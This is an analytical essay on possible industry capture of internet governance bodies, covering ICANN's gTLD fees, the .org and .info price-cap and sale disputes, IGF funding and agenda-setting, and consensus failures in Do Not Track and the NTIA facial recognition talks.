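ICANN confirmed 1,610 applications for new generic top-level domains (gTLDs) for 2026, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. ICANN had planned for 2,000 applications and a total budget of $384 million, so it will have fewer applications to process than it planned for.

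These are large sums for an organisation with an annual budget of $165 million, but ICANN cannot add them to its ordinary income. It sets the fee to recover the programme's costs. The early discussions about the fee took place in closed meetings, according to Com Laude's *First Look*, and then moved to a public meeting in Kigali.

The 2012 round still had about $60 million left after costs and investment gains. By the time of the 2025–26 budget, ICANN's board had approved spending $41 million of that to prepare the next round, and staff expected to ask for another $13 million. Reserving the surplus for the programme kept the windfall out of the general budget, but it also meant that one expansion helped pay for the next.

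ICANN also raised money by auctioning domain name endings that several applicants wanted. It still held $241 million of the proceeds in April 2026. This money is mainly for grants to outside projects, so it does little for ICANN's own finances.

The stronger financial incentive comes from the fees that registries pay once their domain endings are running. In its 2025–26 budget, ICANN expected $13.8 million in fees on names under the newer endings and $28.4 million in fixed fees, nearly all from endings created in the 2012 round. Together these come to about 28% of that year's operating income.

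The 2026 round could have a similar effect. Of the 1,610 applications, 709 conflict with at least one other, and these form 226 competing groups. If one applicant in each group wins and all the other applications succeed, ICANN will add about 1,130 domain endings. At the current rate, the registries running them would pay ICANN about $29 million a year in fixed fees, even if they sold no names. Some applications will fail, and supervising the new registries will cost money, so the net gain will be smaller. ICANN's published five-year projections do not include this income.

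A financial motive does not make the programme a case of capture, and the income figures do not show that registries and registrars pushed ICANN into allowing more endings than the public interest justified. ICANN's stated goals were more competition, innovation and consumer choice, all of which someone with no stake in domain fees could support. The programme also did not suit all businesses. Trademark owners had good reason to dislike it, since each new ending is another place where somebody might misuse their names.

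The cost of applying affects who later gets a seat in ICANN, because a successful applicant becomes a registry and can join the registries' group in the GNSO. North America accounts for 864 of the applications, Africa for 16, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 11. ICANN tried to reduce this barrier with discounts of up to 85% for non-profits and others. Murphy (2026) reported in *Fifty-six orgs get 85% off their gTLD fees* that 56 of the 78 organisations that asked for help qualified. The discounts are useful, but ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) list 481 applicants, so most of the new registries will still be organisations that could afford the full price.

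### The chair who joined an applicant

These incentives looked much worse after ICANN's chair moved to the industry. Peter Dengate Thrush chaired the board when it approved the new programme in June 2011, and left a few days later at the end of a term. Within weeks, Dengate Thrush became executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a company that planned to run new domain endings and later applied for dozens of them.

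The timing was bad, but it does not show that the prospect of a job changed the decision. The GNSO had recommended new domain endings in 2007, and the board had been working on them for years, so it would probably have approved the programme under a different chair. Still, nobody outside ICANN could know what Dengate Thrush had been considering before the vote, and a body that asks the public to trust its judgment should not leave people guessing about that.

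The board responded in December 2011 with a waiting period. A director who voted to approve an application for a new domain ending could not work for a company involved with that ending for 12 months after the decision. In April 2012, the board also gave decisions about the programme to a committee of directors without conflicts of interest.

The waiting period covered decisions about single applicants, where a director could favour one company. It would not have stopped Dengate Thrush, who had voted for the programme as a whole and left before anyone applied. His vote was on creating the market, which was worth more to the industry than any decision about a single applicant. A stricter rule could have covered any company that planned to apply, but it would have made it harder to recruit directors who knew the business.

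Conflict-of-interest rules like these also work only when the conflict is a director's private interest. A director who owns shares in a registry can leave the room during a vote. But every director is responsible for ICANN's budget, so the board can't form a committee of directors who have no stake in ICANN's income.

### Who gives money to the IGF

The IGF secretariat was set up to run on voluntary contributions, which go into a trust fund that the UN administers. The host government separately pays most of the costs of each annual meeting. In 2025 the fund received $2.42 million and spent $1.90 million, according to BTW Media's *The IGF Funding Ledger and the Shape of the Programme*. The amount spent is little more than 1% of what ICANN spends on its operations.

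The nine largest donors since 2006 appear in IGF's *Status of Donors Contributions*, last updated in February 2026:

| Donor | Total given since 2006 |
|---|---|
| Finland | $2,727,730 |
| European Commission | $2,641,969 |
| ICANN | $1,564,120 |
| Germany | $1,427,950 |
| Netherlands | $1,345,007 |
| Number Resource Organization, for the regional bodies that hand out internet addresses | $1,264,946 |
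| Switzerland | $1,001,793 |
| Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet development | $847,000 |
| United Kingdom | $716,143 |

Governments and the European Commission gave about 73% of the money from the nine largest donors. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have donated too, but no company is among the nine, so none can have given more than the United Kingdom did over two decades. A large technology company could easily have paid for the whole secretariat, but none did, which suggests that companies have not treated the trust fund as an important way to gain influence.

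Some industry money arrives indirectly. ICANN's gift comes out of an income that is almost entirely domain fees, and the Internet Society owns the non-profit that runs .org. But companies do not choose how ICANN or the Internet Society spends its money, so an indirect contribution gives them much less leverage than a direct one would.

Some evidence suggests that donors have affected how the IGF works. Switzerland made its contribution conditional on the secretariat being in Geneva, where it is now based. Before 2016, a member of the IGF's programme advisory committee also reportedly hinted that support for the forum would disappear if it adopted reforms that the private sector could not accept. This was closer to the pressure that people worry about, but it was one person's hint, and it concerned the forum's structure rather than the subjects on its programme.

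There is less evidence about the programme itself. BTW Media does not think the donor list proves capture, and cites public consultations, the variety of donors and the IGF's lack of binding powers as limits on donors' influence. Those are sensible reasons for doubt, but they don't rule out smaller effects, such as a committee hesitating to schedule a session that would embarrass a donor. Researchers could look for such effects by comparing how often donors' proposals were accepted before and after they gave.

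### Making the IGF permanent

Until recently, the IGF's future was also uncertain, because the UN had renewed its mandate for a limited time in 2010 and 2015. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which became resolution 80/173 on 17 December 2025, made the IGF a permanent UN forum. It is to have a continuing secretariat with "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures".

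Those words specify neither an amount nor how much should come from the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly invited the Secretary-General to propose a way to ensure sustainable funding before the end of its eightieth session in September 2026. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, about $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The IGF's costs are tiny by comparison, but it would be competing for money with programmes that were losing staff.

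Regular UN funding would make the IGF less dependent on any single donor, but it would also give governments as a group more control over its resources. Several governments already sought a larger role during the negotiations by pressing for a separate governmental segment at the forum, while others feared that this would weaken its multistakeholder character, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. They compromised on a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Nothing suggests that supporters of the separate segment offered money in return, but such requests would be harder to resist if the forum relied on UN budget negotiations.

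### Whether fees are safer than gifts

Defenders of ICANN's model can reply that industry fees free it from financial pressure by governments. This is a strong argument, since ICANN receives no grant that a government could cut to punish a decision it dislikes. That independence matters for a body that manages part of the internet for countries that are often hostile to each other.

A contractual fee also gives a single company less leverage than a gift does. A donor to the IGF can stop giving at any time, while a registry that stops paying ICANN breaks its contract and risks losing the right to run its domain ending. ICANN can also raise registry fees in line with inflation without the registries' consent, as it did in January 2025.

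Registrars have more power, because they vote on part of what they pay. In a letter to them, Fessenden (2026), an ICANN vice president, confirmed that they had approved the 20-cent fee and the shared $3.8 million charge for the current year. In an early dispute, 76 small registrars with about a tenth of the voting power withheld their support for ICANN's budget. They won a 25-cent cap on the transaction fee and a promise to fix the shared charge at $3.8 million for three years, according to InternetNews' *Registrars End Budget Holdout*. Companies can therefore use even a contractual fee as leverage, but these registrars were bargaining over their own bills, and the episode doesn't show that they could have bought a change in domain policy.

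ICANN and the IGF both have savings that would give them time to look for new money if they lost an important source, which weakens threats to withdraw funding. ICANN's reserve fund held $222 million in April 2026, enough to cover more than 16 months of planned spending. The IGF's trust fund ended 2025 with $3.25 million, or about 20 months of spending at that year's rate.

Fees probably protect a body better than gifts do against pressure from one company, but less well against an interest that everyone paying them shares. The registries and registrars that pay ICANN compete with each other, but nearly all of them, like ICANN itself, benefit when people buy more domain names. The governments that support the IGF disagree about a great deal, and a new donor can make up for one that leaves.

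## What appeals and outside authorities could correct: the .org and .info disputes

The contracts that bring ICANN its fees also set the terms on which registries sell domain names. Until 2019, the contracts for .org and .info limited how fast the registries could raise prices. ICANN's staff then agreed to drop the limits, and the registrar Namecheap spent more than six years trying to get them back. It won a ruling that ICANN had broken its own bylaws, but the limits never returned. During the dispute, the owner of the .org registry tried to sell it to a private equity firm. ICANN blocked the sale two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to do so.

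### How the price caps ended

The 2013 contract for .org initially capped the wholesale price that registrars paid for each name at $8.25 a year, and allowed increases of up to 10% a year from 2014. The .info contract worked the same way, starting at $8.16, according to BTW Media.

The .org and .info contracts both ran out in June 2019. ICANN's staff negotiated new ones with Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit that runs .org, and Afilias, the company that then ran .info. ICANN published the .org draft for comment on 18 March, in its *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement* (2019). The drafts followed ICANN's standard contract for the 1,200 or so domain endings from the 2012 round. That contract has no price cap.

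The standard contract protects customers in a different way. A registry generally has to give 180 days' notice before it raises renewal prices, and customers can use that time to renew at the old price for up to ten years. A charity that learns its renewal price will go from $15 to $30 can pay $150 now and avoid the increase for a decade. But it has to have the $150 and hear about the increase in time. The Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain investors, pointed out that nobody had to warn customers to renew early. A charity founded after the increase would get no benefit.

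ICANN's staff counted more than 3,200 comments on .org. ICANN's *Second quarter 2019 Archives by date* (2019) lists 3,326 messages, but the archive runs a month past the deadline, which may explain the difference. Another 514 comments concerned .info. In an analysis that CircleID (2020) published, the Internet Commerce Association calculated that 98.1% of the .org comments opposed the new terms. These numbers call for some caution because most of the comments seem to have come from a template that the association had put online. Namecheap estimated that its customers had sent about a fifth of them.

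The arguments deserved an answer no matter how many people had copied them. The YMCA, National Public Radio and other non-profits wrote that the public trusted .org names and that non-profits relied on predictable prices to plan their budgets. The American Society of Association Executives argued that companies had sometimes paid millions of dollars for the new endings, whereas the registries for older endings were contractors looking after something that already existed. Others described the cost of telling clients, reprinting materials and reconfiguring services when moving to a new name.

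ICANN had given way to similar objections in 2006, when it proposed dropping the price caps on .org and .info, received over 2,000 comments, and then renegotiated the contracts to keep the caps. In 2019 the staff went ahead with removing the caps and signed the contracts on 30 June. *ICANN explains how .org pricing decision was made* (Murphy, 2019) reported that responsibility seemed to lie with the chief executive, Göran Marby. The staff had consulted the board twice, and the board had not objected, but it never voted.

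### Ohashi's charge of capture

*The Case for Regulatory Capture at ICANN* (Ohashi, 2019) examined who had supported the change. According to a summary by the trade news site Domain Name Wire, every supporter Ohashi could trace had a conflict of interest. They included lobbyists for PIR or for Verisign, which runs .com, and members of chapters of the Internet Society, which owns PIR.

Domain Incite's *.org now has no price caps, but “no specific plans” to raise prices* called the argument "a bit flimsy" because nobody Ohashi named had any power over the decision. The objection is fair. If ICANN could disregard 98% of the comments, the other 2% are unlikely to have persuaded it. The registries also didn't need friendly comments, since they were negotiating the contracts themselves.

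Ohashi also complained that the staff's report on the comments left out the joint letter from the YMCA and the other non-profits. In fact, the staff quoted the letter but did not respond to it, and their failure to respond became central to Namecheap's case.

### What the review panel found

Namecheap buys names from both registries to sell to its customers, so it had a commercial interest in keeping the registries' prices down. It asked ICANN's board to reconsider, and the board refused in November 2019. In February 2020, Namecheap began an Independent Review Process (IRP), the arbitration procedure for claims that ICANN broke its bylaws.

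Each side chose one arbitrator, and those two chose a chair. Namecheap had to show that the alleged breach had affected it, then prove its case on the balance of probabilities. ICANN argued that Namecheap had suffered no harm. The panel disagreed, because Namecheap faced a real risk of higher prices and had an interest in a fair procedure.

The panel ruled in December 2022, almost three years after the claim, that ICANN had broken its rules in three ways (Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth, 2022, *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel*).

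The first breach was a lack of openness. ICANN's bylaws require it to explain its decisions in detail, including how public comments affected them. The staff summarised the main objections quite well, but then repeated, almost word for word, the explanation they had given before anybody commented. They did not say why .org's special position or the cost of switching did not matter.

ICANN's use of economic evidence was even weaker. When Namecheap asked for reconsideration, the board defended the decision to remove the price caps by citing a 2009 analysis by the economist Dennis Carlton. Carlton had concluded that new domain endings did not need price caps, partly because the caps on older endings would help keep everyone's prices down. ICANN therefore justified removing the old caps with an argument that depended on them. Carlton had also drafted a newer report in 2019, but only ICANN's lawyers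 and one vice president received it, and the board did not know it existed.

The panel could not reconstruct how the staff had reached their decision, because ICANN withheld nearly all the internal documents as confidential legal advice. In the emails it did produce, Russ Weinstein, who led the negotiations, called removing the caps a "potential hot topic" and gave this as a reason to delay the .info consultation until after a board meeting. Another employee suggested simplifying the draft's explanation of the change because its careful wording made the change stand out. Hendrix and colleagues thought ICANN was overusing legal privilege, but did not question its good faith.

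The second breach was that the staff had made a decision that belonged to the board. ICANN had described the renewals as routine business, but the panel held that removing the caps was "a policy matter that required Board action" (Domain Incite, *IRP panel tells ICANN to stop being so secretive, again*). Informal briefings were not a substitute for a vote. The third breach was that ICANN had not followed a proper procedure for determining what would serve the global public interest.

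Namecheap failed to prove that ICANN discriminated by removing the price caps on .org and .info while .com and .net kept theirs. The American government required the cap on .com, and Verisign, which runs both .com and .net, had turned down the standard contract. ICANN had encouraged every older registry whose contract came up for renewal after 2014 to switch to it. The panel reasoned that ICANN could apply even a bad policy consistently, and so without discrimination.

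Verisign chose to keep a limit on its own prices. The panel suggested that it may have feared another backlash like the one in 2005, when a plan to remove price controls from .com and .net led to an antitrust lawsuit. If so, the threat of public anger preserved a price limit that ICANN's staff would have removed.

### Why the ruling did not restore the caps

Namecheap wanted the panel to annul the decision, but the panel said it had no authority to do so. Under the bylaws, a panel can "declare" that ICANN broke its rules but can only "recommend" what to do about it. Reforms in 2016 allowed panels to review staff decisions as well as the board's, but gave them no power to order a remedy. When Namecheap later brought a second claim, ICANN (2024) replied that the first panel had confirmed these limits at least seven times.

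Bringing back the caps would ordinarily have required the agreement of PIR and Afilias, which had signed ten-year contracts and were not parties to the case.

The limit on the panel's powers is reasonable up to a point. Three arbitrators who have heard one dispute are poorly equipped to set prices for millions of names, and the panel itself said it had no expertise in ICANN's internal operations. But the limit also means ICANN decides how to correct its own breaches. A formal board decision is also harder to challenge than a staff decision, because a panel examines staff decisions afresh but must not replace the board's reasonable business judgment with its own. By sending the question to the board, the panel gave ICANN a way to reach the same result with more protection from review.

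The panel recommended that the board consider an open process, with a wide range of participants, on whether price caps were in the public interest. It also suggested hiring an economist. If the board then favoured caps, the panel said, ICANN should try to renegotiate the contracts.

The board hired Gregory Leonard of the consultancy Charles River Associates. Leonard concluded that neither .org nor .info had "substantial and durable market power", according to a board paper from ICANN (2024). The main evidence was that in the four years without a cap since 2019, the price of .org had not risen, and the price of .info had risen no faster than the old cap would have allowed. Leonard also found that both had been losing registrations while other domain endings grew.

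Domain Name Wire's *ICANN publishes economic analysis about price controls in .org and .info* (2024) objected that the analysis did not properly address customers who are locked in. A charity that has used the same address for 20 years cannot switch as easily as a new one, which can choose among more than a thousand endings. Evidence to the panel also suggested that .org has few close substitutes: PIR's own alternatives for non-profits, .ngo and .ong, had attracted only about 4,000 registrants, compared with more than 10 million for .org.

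Namecheap added that Leonard had not estimated how demand would respond to higher prices, and that the registries might be waiting for the dispute to end before raising them. The second point is a serious problem for the study, because a registry that knows ICANN is reviewing its prices has good reason to be careful. Four years of restraint under review are therefore weak evidence of what it would do later. Leonard answered the criticisms in a second report but did not change the conclusion.

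On 10 November 2024, the board voted to leave both contracts without price caps. It listed Leonard's reports, Namecheap's reply and the 2019 comments among the material it had considered, but no new public consultation. It had therefore followed the advice about an economist much more fully than the advice about an open process. Still, the people responsible for the policy voted on it and published their reasons, which they had not done in 2019.

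Namecheap had meanwhile gone to court in Los Angeles. In February 2025, the court confirmed the panel's ruling as a judgment. Namecheap then asked the court to make ICANN approach the registries about price controls. *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* (Murphy, 2025) reports that the court refused on 31 July 2025. The court said that ICANN had considered the recommendations, so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce".

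Namecheap withdrew the claim in its second IRP in November 2025, so no panel has decided whether the board's 2024 vote complied with the bylaws. BTW Media found no amendment restoring the caps as of 31 July 2026, and no published result from a review of ICANN's decision-making that the board had requested when it voted. The contracts run until 2029. Namecheap had recovered $58,750 in arbitration costs and about $1,560 in court costs.

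### What the registries charged afterwards

Murphy reported that PIR had still not raised its price by August 2025. Identity Digital, the for-profit company that now runs .info, had raised its price every year.

| Wholesale price per year | .org | .info |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Just under $10 | $10.84 |
| 2025 | Just under $10 | $19.00 |
| 2019 price plus 10% a year until 2025 | About $17.70 | $19.20 |

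The price of .info rose by 75% in six years, or about 9.8% a year. Six increases of 10% would have taken it to $19.20, only 20 cents above the actual price. The old contract may have allowed a higher price, because BTW Media describes the 10% limit as applying to the previous year's maximum, not the price the registry actually charged. On that reading, the maximum for .info would have reached about $25.60 by 2025.

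Either way, the old cap would have allowed a price of $19, although the increase in a single year could have exceeded 10% even if the average did not. These figures give no sign that removing the caps has made anyone pay more so far. That weakens the charge of capture, because it is hard to identify a loss to the public.

This does not prove Leonard right, though. If competition had been holding down the price of .info, it would be a strange coincidence for the price to rise at almost exactly the maximum rate the old cap allowed. Perhaps Identity Digital thinks 10% a year is the largest increase it can make without prompting ICANN to restore the cap. Its costs may also have risen. The reason cannot be determined from the prices alone, and the registry is free to raise them faster at any time.

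Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that the registries caused the change. ICANN told the panel that both registries had asked for the standard contract, but ICANN's staff wanted it too and had been encouraging other registries to adopt it for years. The staff had no obvious financial motive, since ICANN's fee on each name stays the same when the price goes up. The industry was also divided, with registrars objecting that ICANN had done no proper market analysis.

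Domain Name Wire offered a simpler explanation, that the staff had made up their minds beforehand because ICANN does not want to regulate prices. This fits the evidence at least as well as capture does. ICANN withheld most of the documents that might show which explanation is right.

### The sale that ICANN refused

On 13 November 2019, less than five months after the .org price cap ended, PIR announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. News outlets widely reported a price of about $1.1 billion. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) put the endowment that the Internet Society would receive at $1 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt.

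With the cap gone, PIR's non-profit status was one of its customers' main protections against higher prices. Leonard and Carlton both relied on that status when they argued that .org did not need a cap, and Carlton accepted that it would be reasonable to investigate a change to for-profit ownership. If a new owner had raised .org's price as fast as .info's rose, the price of .org would have reached about $17.50 by 2025. On 10.5 million names, that would have brought in nearly $80 million more a year, assuming every customer stayed.

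Ethos and PIR responded to this worry by offering a binding limit on price increases until June 2027 and a "Stewardship Council" that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and users' data. PIR's directors would approve the council's members, so ICANN's board thought the council could be "captured by or beholden to" PIR's owners.

PIR's contracts required ICANN's consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that consent. ICANN therefore had a direct veto over the sale, a power no AI summit has over a company's plans. ICANN's staff sent PIR three rounds of questions, and its board held a public forum and received more than 30 letters about the sale. Many people objected that a private equity firm would want profits, and that the buyers had barely consulted the non-profits that used .org.

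The board refused on 30 April 2020. It pointed out that the debt would benefit the investors rather than .org, that Ethos had never run a registry, and that PIR would not disclose exactly who owned what. ICANN also said in a public statement that the new company had "no meaningful plan to protect or serve the .ORG community".

### How much the attorney general's letter mattered

California's attorney general supervises the state's non-profits, including ICANN, and had been investigating the sale since January. On 15 April 2020, the attorney general wrote that "ICANN must exercise its authority to withhold approval", warned about the debt and the secrecy surrounding Ethos's plans, and promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profits.

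In its resolution, the board acknowledged the letter as one reason for the refusal but said that it "does not alone determine or require this outcome". Some evidence supports this. ICANN had been asking difficult questions since December, and sent its last set 12 days before the letter arrived. The authorities in Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had also not yet approved its conversion to a for-profit company.

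But the board also had a reason to play down the letter, because a global body does not want to appear to take orders from one American state. By approving the sale, the board would have risked a legal fight with its own supervisor over a deal that almost no one supported except the parties and their advisers. The letter probably made approval very difficult. It is unclear whether the directors would have refused without it, since the resolution does not show which way they were leaning before 15 April.

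Critics of the refusal objected that ICANN had exceeded its remit, which is to keep the domain name system stable and secure. For-profit companies run many other registries without trouble. Less than a year earlier, ICANN had trusted the market to protect .org's customers from high prices. Now it was judging whether a buyer would serve those customers well, which looks a lot like regulation.

The best answer to this is the contract PIR had signed, which, according to the resolution, allowed ICANN to consider the public interest and the interests of .org's users when deciding on a change of control. ICANN had also given .org to the Internet Society in 2002 on the basis of a plan for a non-profit registry. A registry that cannot repay its debts might stop working properly, which is a concern even on the narrowest view of ICANN's job.

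The objection is stronger against the attorney general, who wrote on behalf of California's public interest, although people all over the world use .org. The United States had given up its supervision of ICANN in 2016, yet a single U.S. state could still put heavy pressure on the organization. Many non-profits welcomed the result in this case, but they might feel differently if a later attorney general wanted ICANN to do something they opposed.

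Timing also helps explain why the sale failed and the price caps stayed off. The attorney general wrote before ICANN had agreed to the sale, when ICANN could keep .org as it was by refusing. The panel ruled three and a half years after ICANN had signed the new contracts, when changing them would have required the registries' consent. Namecheap had used the IRP's emergency procedure in February 2020 to ask for a halt to the sale and to the removal of the .org cap. By then the contracts had been in force for almost eight months, and the emergency arbitrator refused.

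## Who sets the agenda, and what consensus rules allow companies to block

Appeals and outside authorities can only correct decisions already made. A company that likes things as they are may be better off if a question never comes up, or if people discuss it and fail to agree. Whether it comes up depends on who sets the agenda, and the body's decision-making rule determines what happens if people disagree.

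### How the IGF chooses its subjects

The IGF starts planning each annual meeting by asking the public for themes. For the 2026 meeting, in Nairobi in December, the secretariat promised to analyse every submission, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Thematic Inputs into 2026 IGF*. Anyone could then suggest ideas at open consultations in Nairobi and online, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 preparatory process begins with open consultations and MAG meeting*.

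The Internet Governance Forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), a committee of 40 people, advises the UN Secretary-General on the forum's programme and schedule. It also chooses some of the work done between meetings. For 2026 it reviewed more than 60 proposals and approved four "policy networks", one of them on AI, according to the forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026*.

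According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF MAG Renewal 2026*, the UN Secretary-General appoints this committee's members after considering nominations from each group and the wider community, and they serve in a personal capacity. Companies therefore cannot vote themselves onto it. But Panday, who studied the MAG for the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, reported that only eight of the 21 new members in 2016 were their own groups' official choices. UN officials in New York had picked the others without publishing their criteria. Panday argued that this kind of secrecy rewards lobbying and patronage.

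The study also counted everyone who sat on the MAG between 2006 and 2015. The table compares those counts with the 2026 membership, taken from the Internet Governance Forum's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026*.

| Group | Everyone appointed, 2006–2015 | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 76 (39%) | 13 (32.5%) |
| Private sector | 64 (33%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| Civil society | 33 (17%) | 9 (22.5%) |
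| Academia | 13 (7%) | No separate group |
| Technical community | 10 (5%) | 9 (22.5%) |

A decade of appointments can't quite be compared with a single year, but the private sector clearly has a smaller share than it used to. It also has few of the most experienced members. The UN kept nine people for an extra term in 2026, and only one came from the private sector, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *MAG 2026 Members*. The private sector's nine members include employees of the telecoms company Ericsson and the International Chamber of Commerce. None works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models.

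These labels don't show how many members come from the domain name industry, though. The technical community's members include employees of ICANN, the Internet Society and Nominet, which runs .uk. The MAG's chair works for the organisation that runs .asia. Panday also found that most of the 20 people from outside government on the first MAG had ties to ICANN and the bodies around it. This mattered because the IGF came out of a dispute over ICANN's legitimacy. People who know how domain names work are useful on such a committee, but they also have a reason to steer it away from awkward questions about ICANN.

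Panday reported that the number of industry members on the MAG jumped to 40 in 2012 and suggested that this might point to "attempts at capture". The number is hard to believe, because the MAG had only 56 members even in 2015, and governments consistently held about 40% of the seats. Even a real jump would not have shown capture by itself, since the UN chose the members and nobody has traced their effect on the programme.

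### Whether a forum without decisions suits companies

Business groups wanted the IGF to have little power. When the UN held consultations on the new forum in early 2006, a coalition of business associations insisted that it had no "decision-making or policy-making authority", according to Panday. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, wanted it to make recommendations wherever people agreed. Brazil hoped it would start treaty negotiations.

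The coalition largely got what it wanted, although the IGF's founding mandate allows recommendations "where appropriate". Canada, Nominet and the Internet Society had also opposed a policymaking forum. Some of them may have worried about giving governments control of the internet, which is a reasonable fear even for those with no commercial interest. Corporate capture could therefore explain the outcome, but an alliance of companies, engineers and cautious governments could explain it at least as well.

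The best defence of such a forum is that people speak more freely when nothing they say can end up in a rule. An engineer can admit that a security measure works badly if no one is about to make it compulsory. In 2006 the scholar William Drake argued for the IGF as a continuing process of dialogue and learning. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, uses a similar argument to defend confidential talks among its members, calling them an "opportunity to be frank".

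The argument is weaker for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) than for private talks, because a company's lawyers will worry about a damaging remark in a public session whether or not a vote follows. Companies also don't seem especially keen to attend. The IGF now runs a programme to strengthen business leaders' participation, which it would hardly need if they found the forum valuable. A forum that makes no decisions probably suits companies mainly because it doesn't threaten them. It serves groups that want new rules less well, because they can spend years raising a subject there without getting a rule.

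### Why failure to agree favours one side

Bodies that do make rules often require consensus, meaning that a rule passes only if nobody with a serious objection still opposes it. Although anybody can block a rule, consensus doesn't protect everyone equally, because blocking is useful only to people who prefer having no rule.

Suppose companies and privacy groups are negotiating over shop cameras that recognise customers' faces. The numbers below are made up and represent how much each side likes each outcome.

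| Outcome | Companies | Privacy groups |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate rule, by agreement | 7 | 6 |
| Strict law | 3 | 8 |

The moderate rule has the highest total, 13. But if failure to agree means no rule, the companies get 10 instead of 7, so they refuse. They can block the rule without a good argument or even a majority. The privacy groups can refuse too, but they would get nothing by doing so.

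Suppose lawmakers will pass the strict law with probability *p* if the talks fail. The companies can then expect 10(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 10 − 7*p*, from failure, so they will prefer the moderate rule if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. The privacy groups can expect 8*p* from failure, so they will hold out for the law if *p* is above 75%. Both sides want a deal only if *p* is between those two figures.

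Legal scholars call this kind of unattractive fallback a penalty default because it penalises people for failing to agree. *When the Default Is No Penalty* (Kaminski, 2016) applied the idea to privacy talks hosted by the US Commerce Department. The United States had so little federal privacy law that companies risked almost nothing if the talks failed. Kaminski added that companies might see the talks themselves as the penalty, since an agreement could only restrict what they were already free to do.

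The example assumes that companies will follow a rule once it exists. That assumption failed in the case of Do Not Track.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a web browser setting that told websites the user did not want to be tracked. W3C set up a working group in September 2011 to define what websites should do when they received the signal. Advertisers were willing to stop showing these users targeted advertisements but wanted to keep collecting data about them. Privacy advocates thought the signal's purpose was to stop the collection.

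In July 2013, the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry umbrella group, proposed a compromise. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), companies would have kept less information about the exact pages a person visited but could still have recorded general interests such as "interested in travel". The chairs of the W3C working group rejected the proposal and continued with a different draft. The advertisers had no formal veto because, as W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* explained in defending the decision, "consensus does not mean unanimity".

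The alliance left the group on 17 September 2013. Mastria (2013), its managing director, wrote that after two years the group had not even agreed on a definition of "tracking", and accused the former co-chair Peter Swire of abandoning the usual procedure. Swire (2013) replied the same day that the group had spent months on the alliance's proposals, so long that consumer advocates complained. He also pointed to about 40 pages of written reasons for the July decision. But he no longer saw a way to reach a standard that both sides would actively support.

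Privacy advocates were losing patience too. That autumn, W3C polled participants on whether to continue, and one of the five options was "no confidence". Schunter (2013), another of the chairs, told the group that W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, would make the final decision. Of the 43 people who answered, 22 wanted to continue in some form and 20 chose "no confidence", according to MediaPost's *Tim Berners-Lee To Decide Fate Of W3C Privacy Group*. The advertising alliance and two of its strongest critics, Jeff Chester and John Simpson, all voted to stop. Another 66 participants did not vote, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt*, so about a fifth of those eligible voted to continue.

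Companies were divided. Microsoft (2013), which had built the setting into its browser, supported more work on the standard. Some advertising associations on the alliance's own board stayed in the group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*.

The group carried on and published a detailed specification, but few websites used it. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to the official notice (Jia, 2019). While preparing the final text, the staff and chairs discussed whom to hold responsible. According to one draft, too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard. Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, suggested that the problem was too few websites.

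The standard therefore failed mainly because W3C standards are voluntary, not because of the consensus rule. W3C overruled the advertisers and still could not make anyone obey the signal. Advertising companies could block the standard by ignoring it, even if they had lost every vote. Legislators later intervened, and by the time the Future of Privacy Forum compared newer tools for sending opt-out requests, seven American states had privacy laws that required companies to honour such requests.

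### The facial recognition talks

The Commerce Department's talks on facial recognition are a better example of a veto within the negotiations. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the talks, announced them on 3 December 2013. It wanted a code of conduct that companies would adopt voluntarily but that the authorities could then enforce. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* lists 11 meetings between February 2014 and June 2015.

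On 16 June 2015, all nine privacy and consumer advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. Their joint statement, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), explained that industry representatives would not name a single concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission. The advocates could not get agreement even on what they thought was the easiest case, in which a company that people have never heard of identifies them by name as they walk down the street.

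Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA*, blamed the incentives, saying that companies had no reason to accept anything that "might constrain their current or future business practices". This corresponds to the example with made-up numbers when *p* is close to zero.

Companies' behavior elsewhere supports this explanation. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the nine, said that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in, partly because some state laws required consent. But the trade associations at the talks took a harder line than the companies they represented, as Bedoya told CIO in *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. This may be because an association has to satisfy its most reluctant members. Bedoya had a side in the dispute, but his claim about state law is consistent with Kaminski's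 argument, since companies asked for consent where they would otherwise have faced a penalty.

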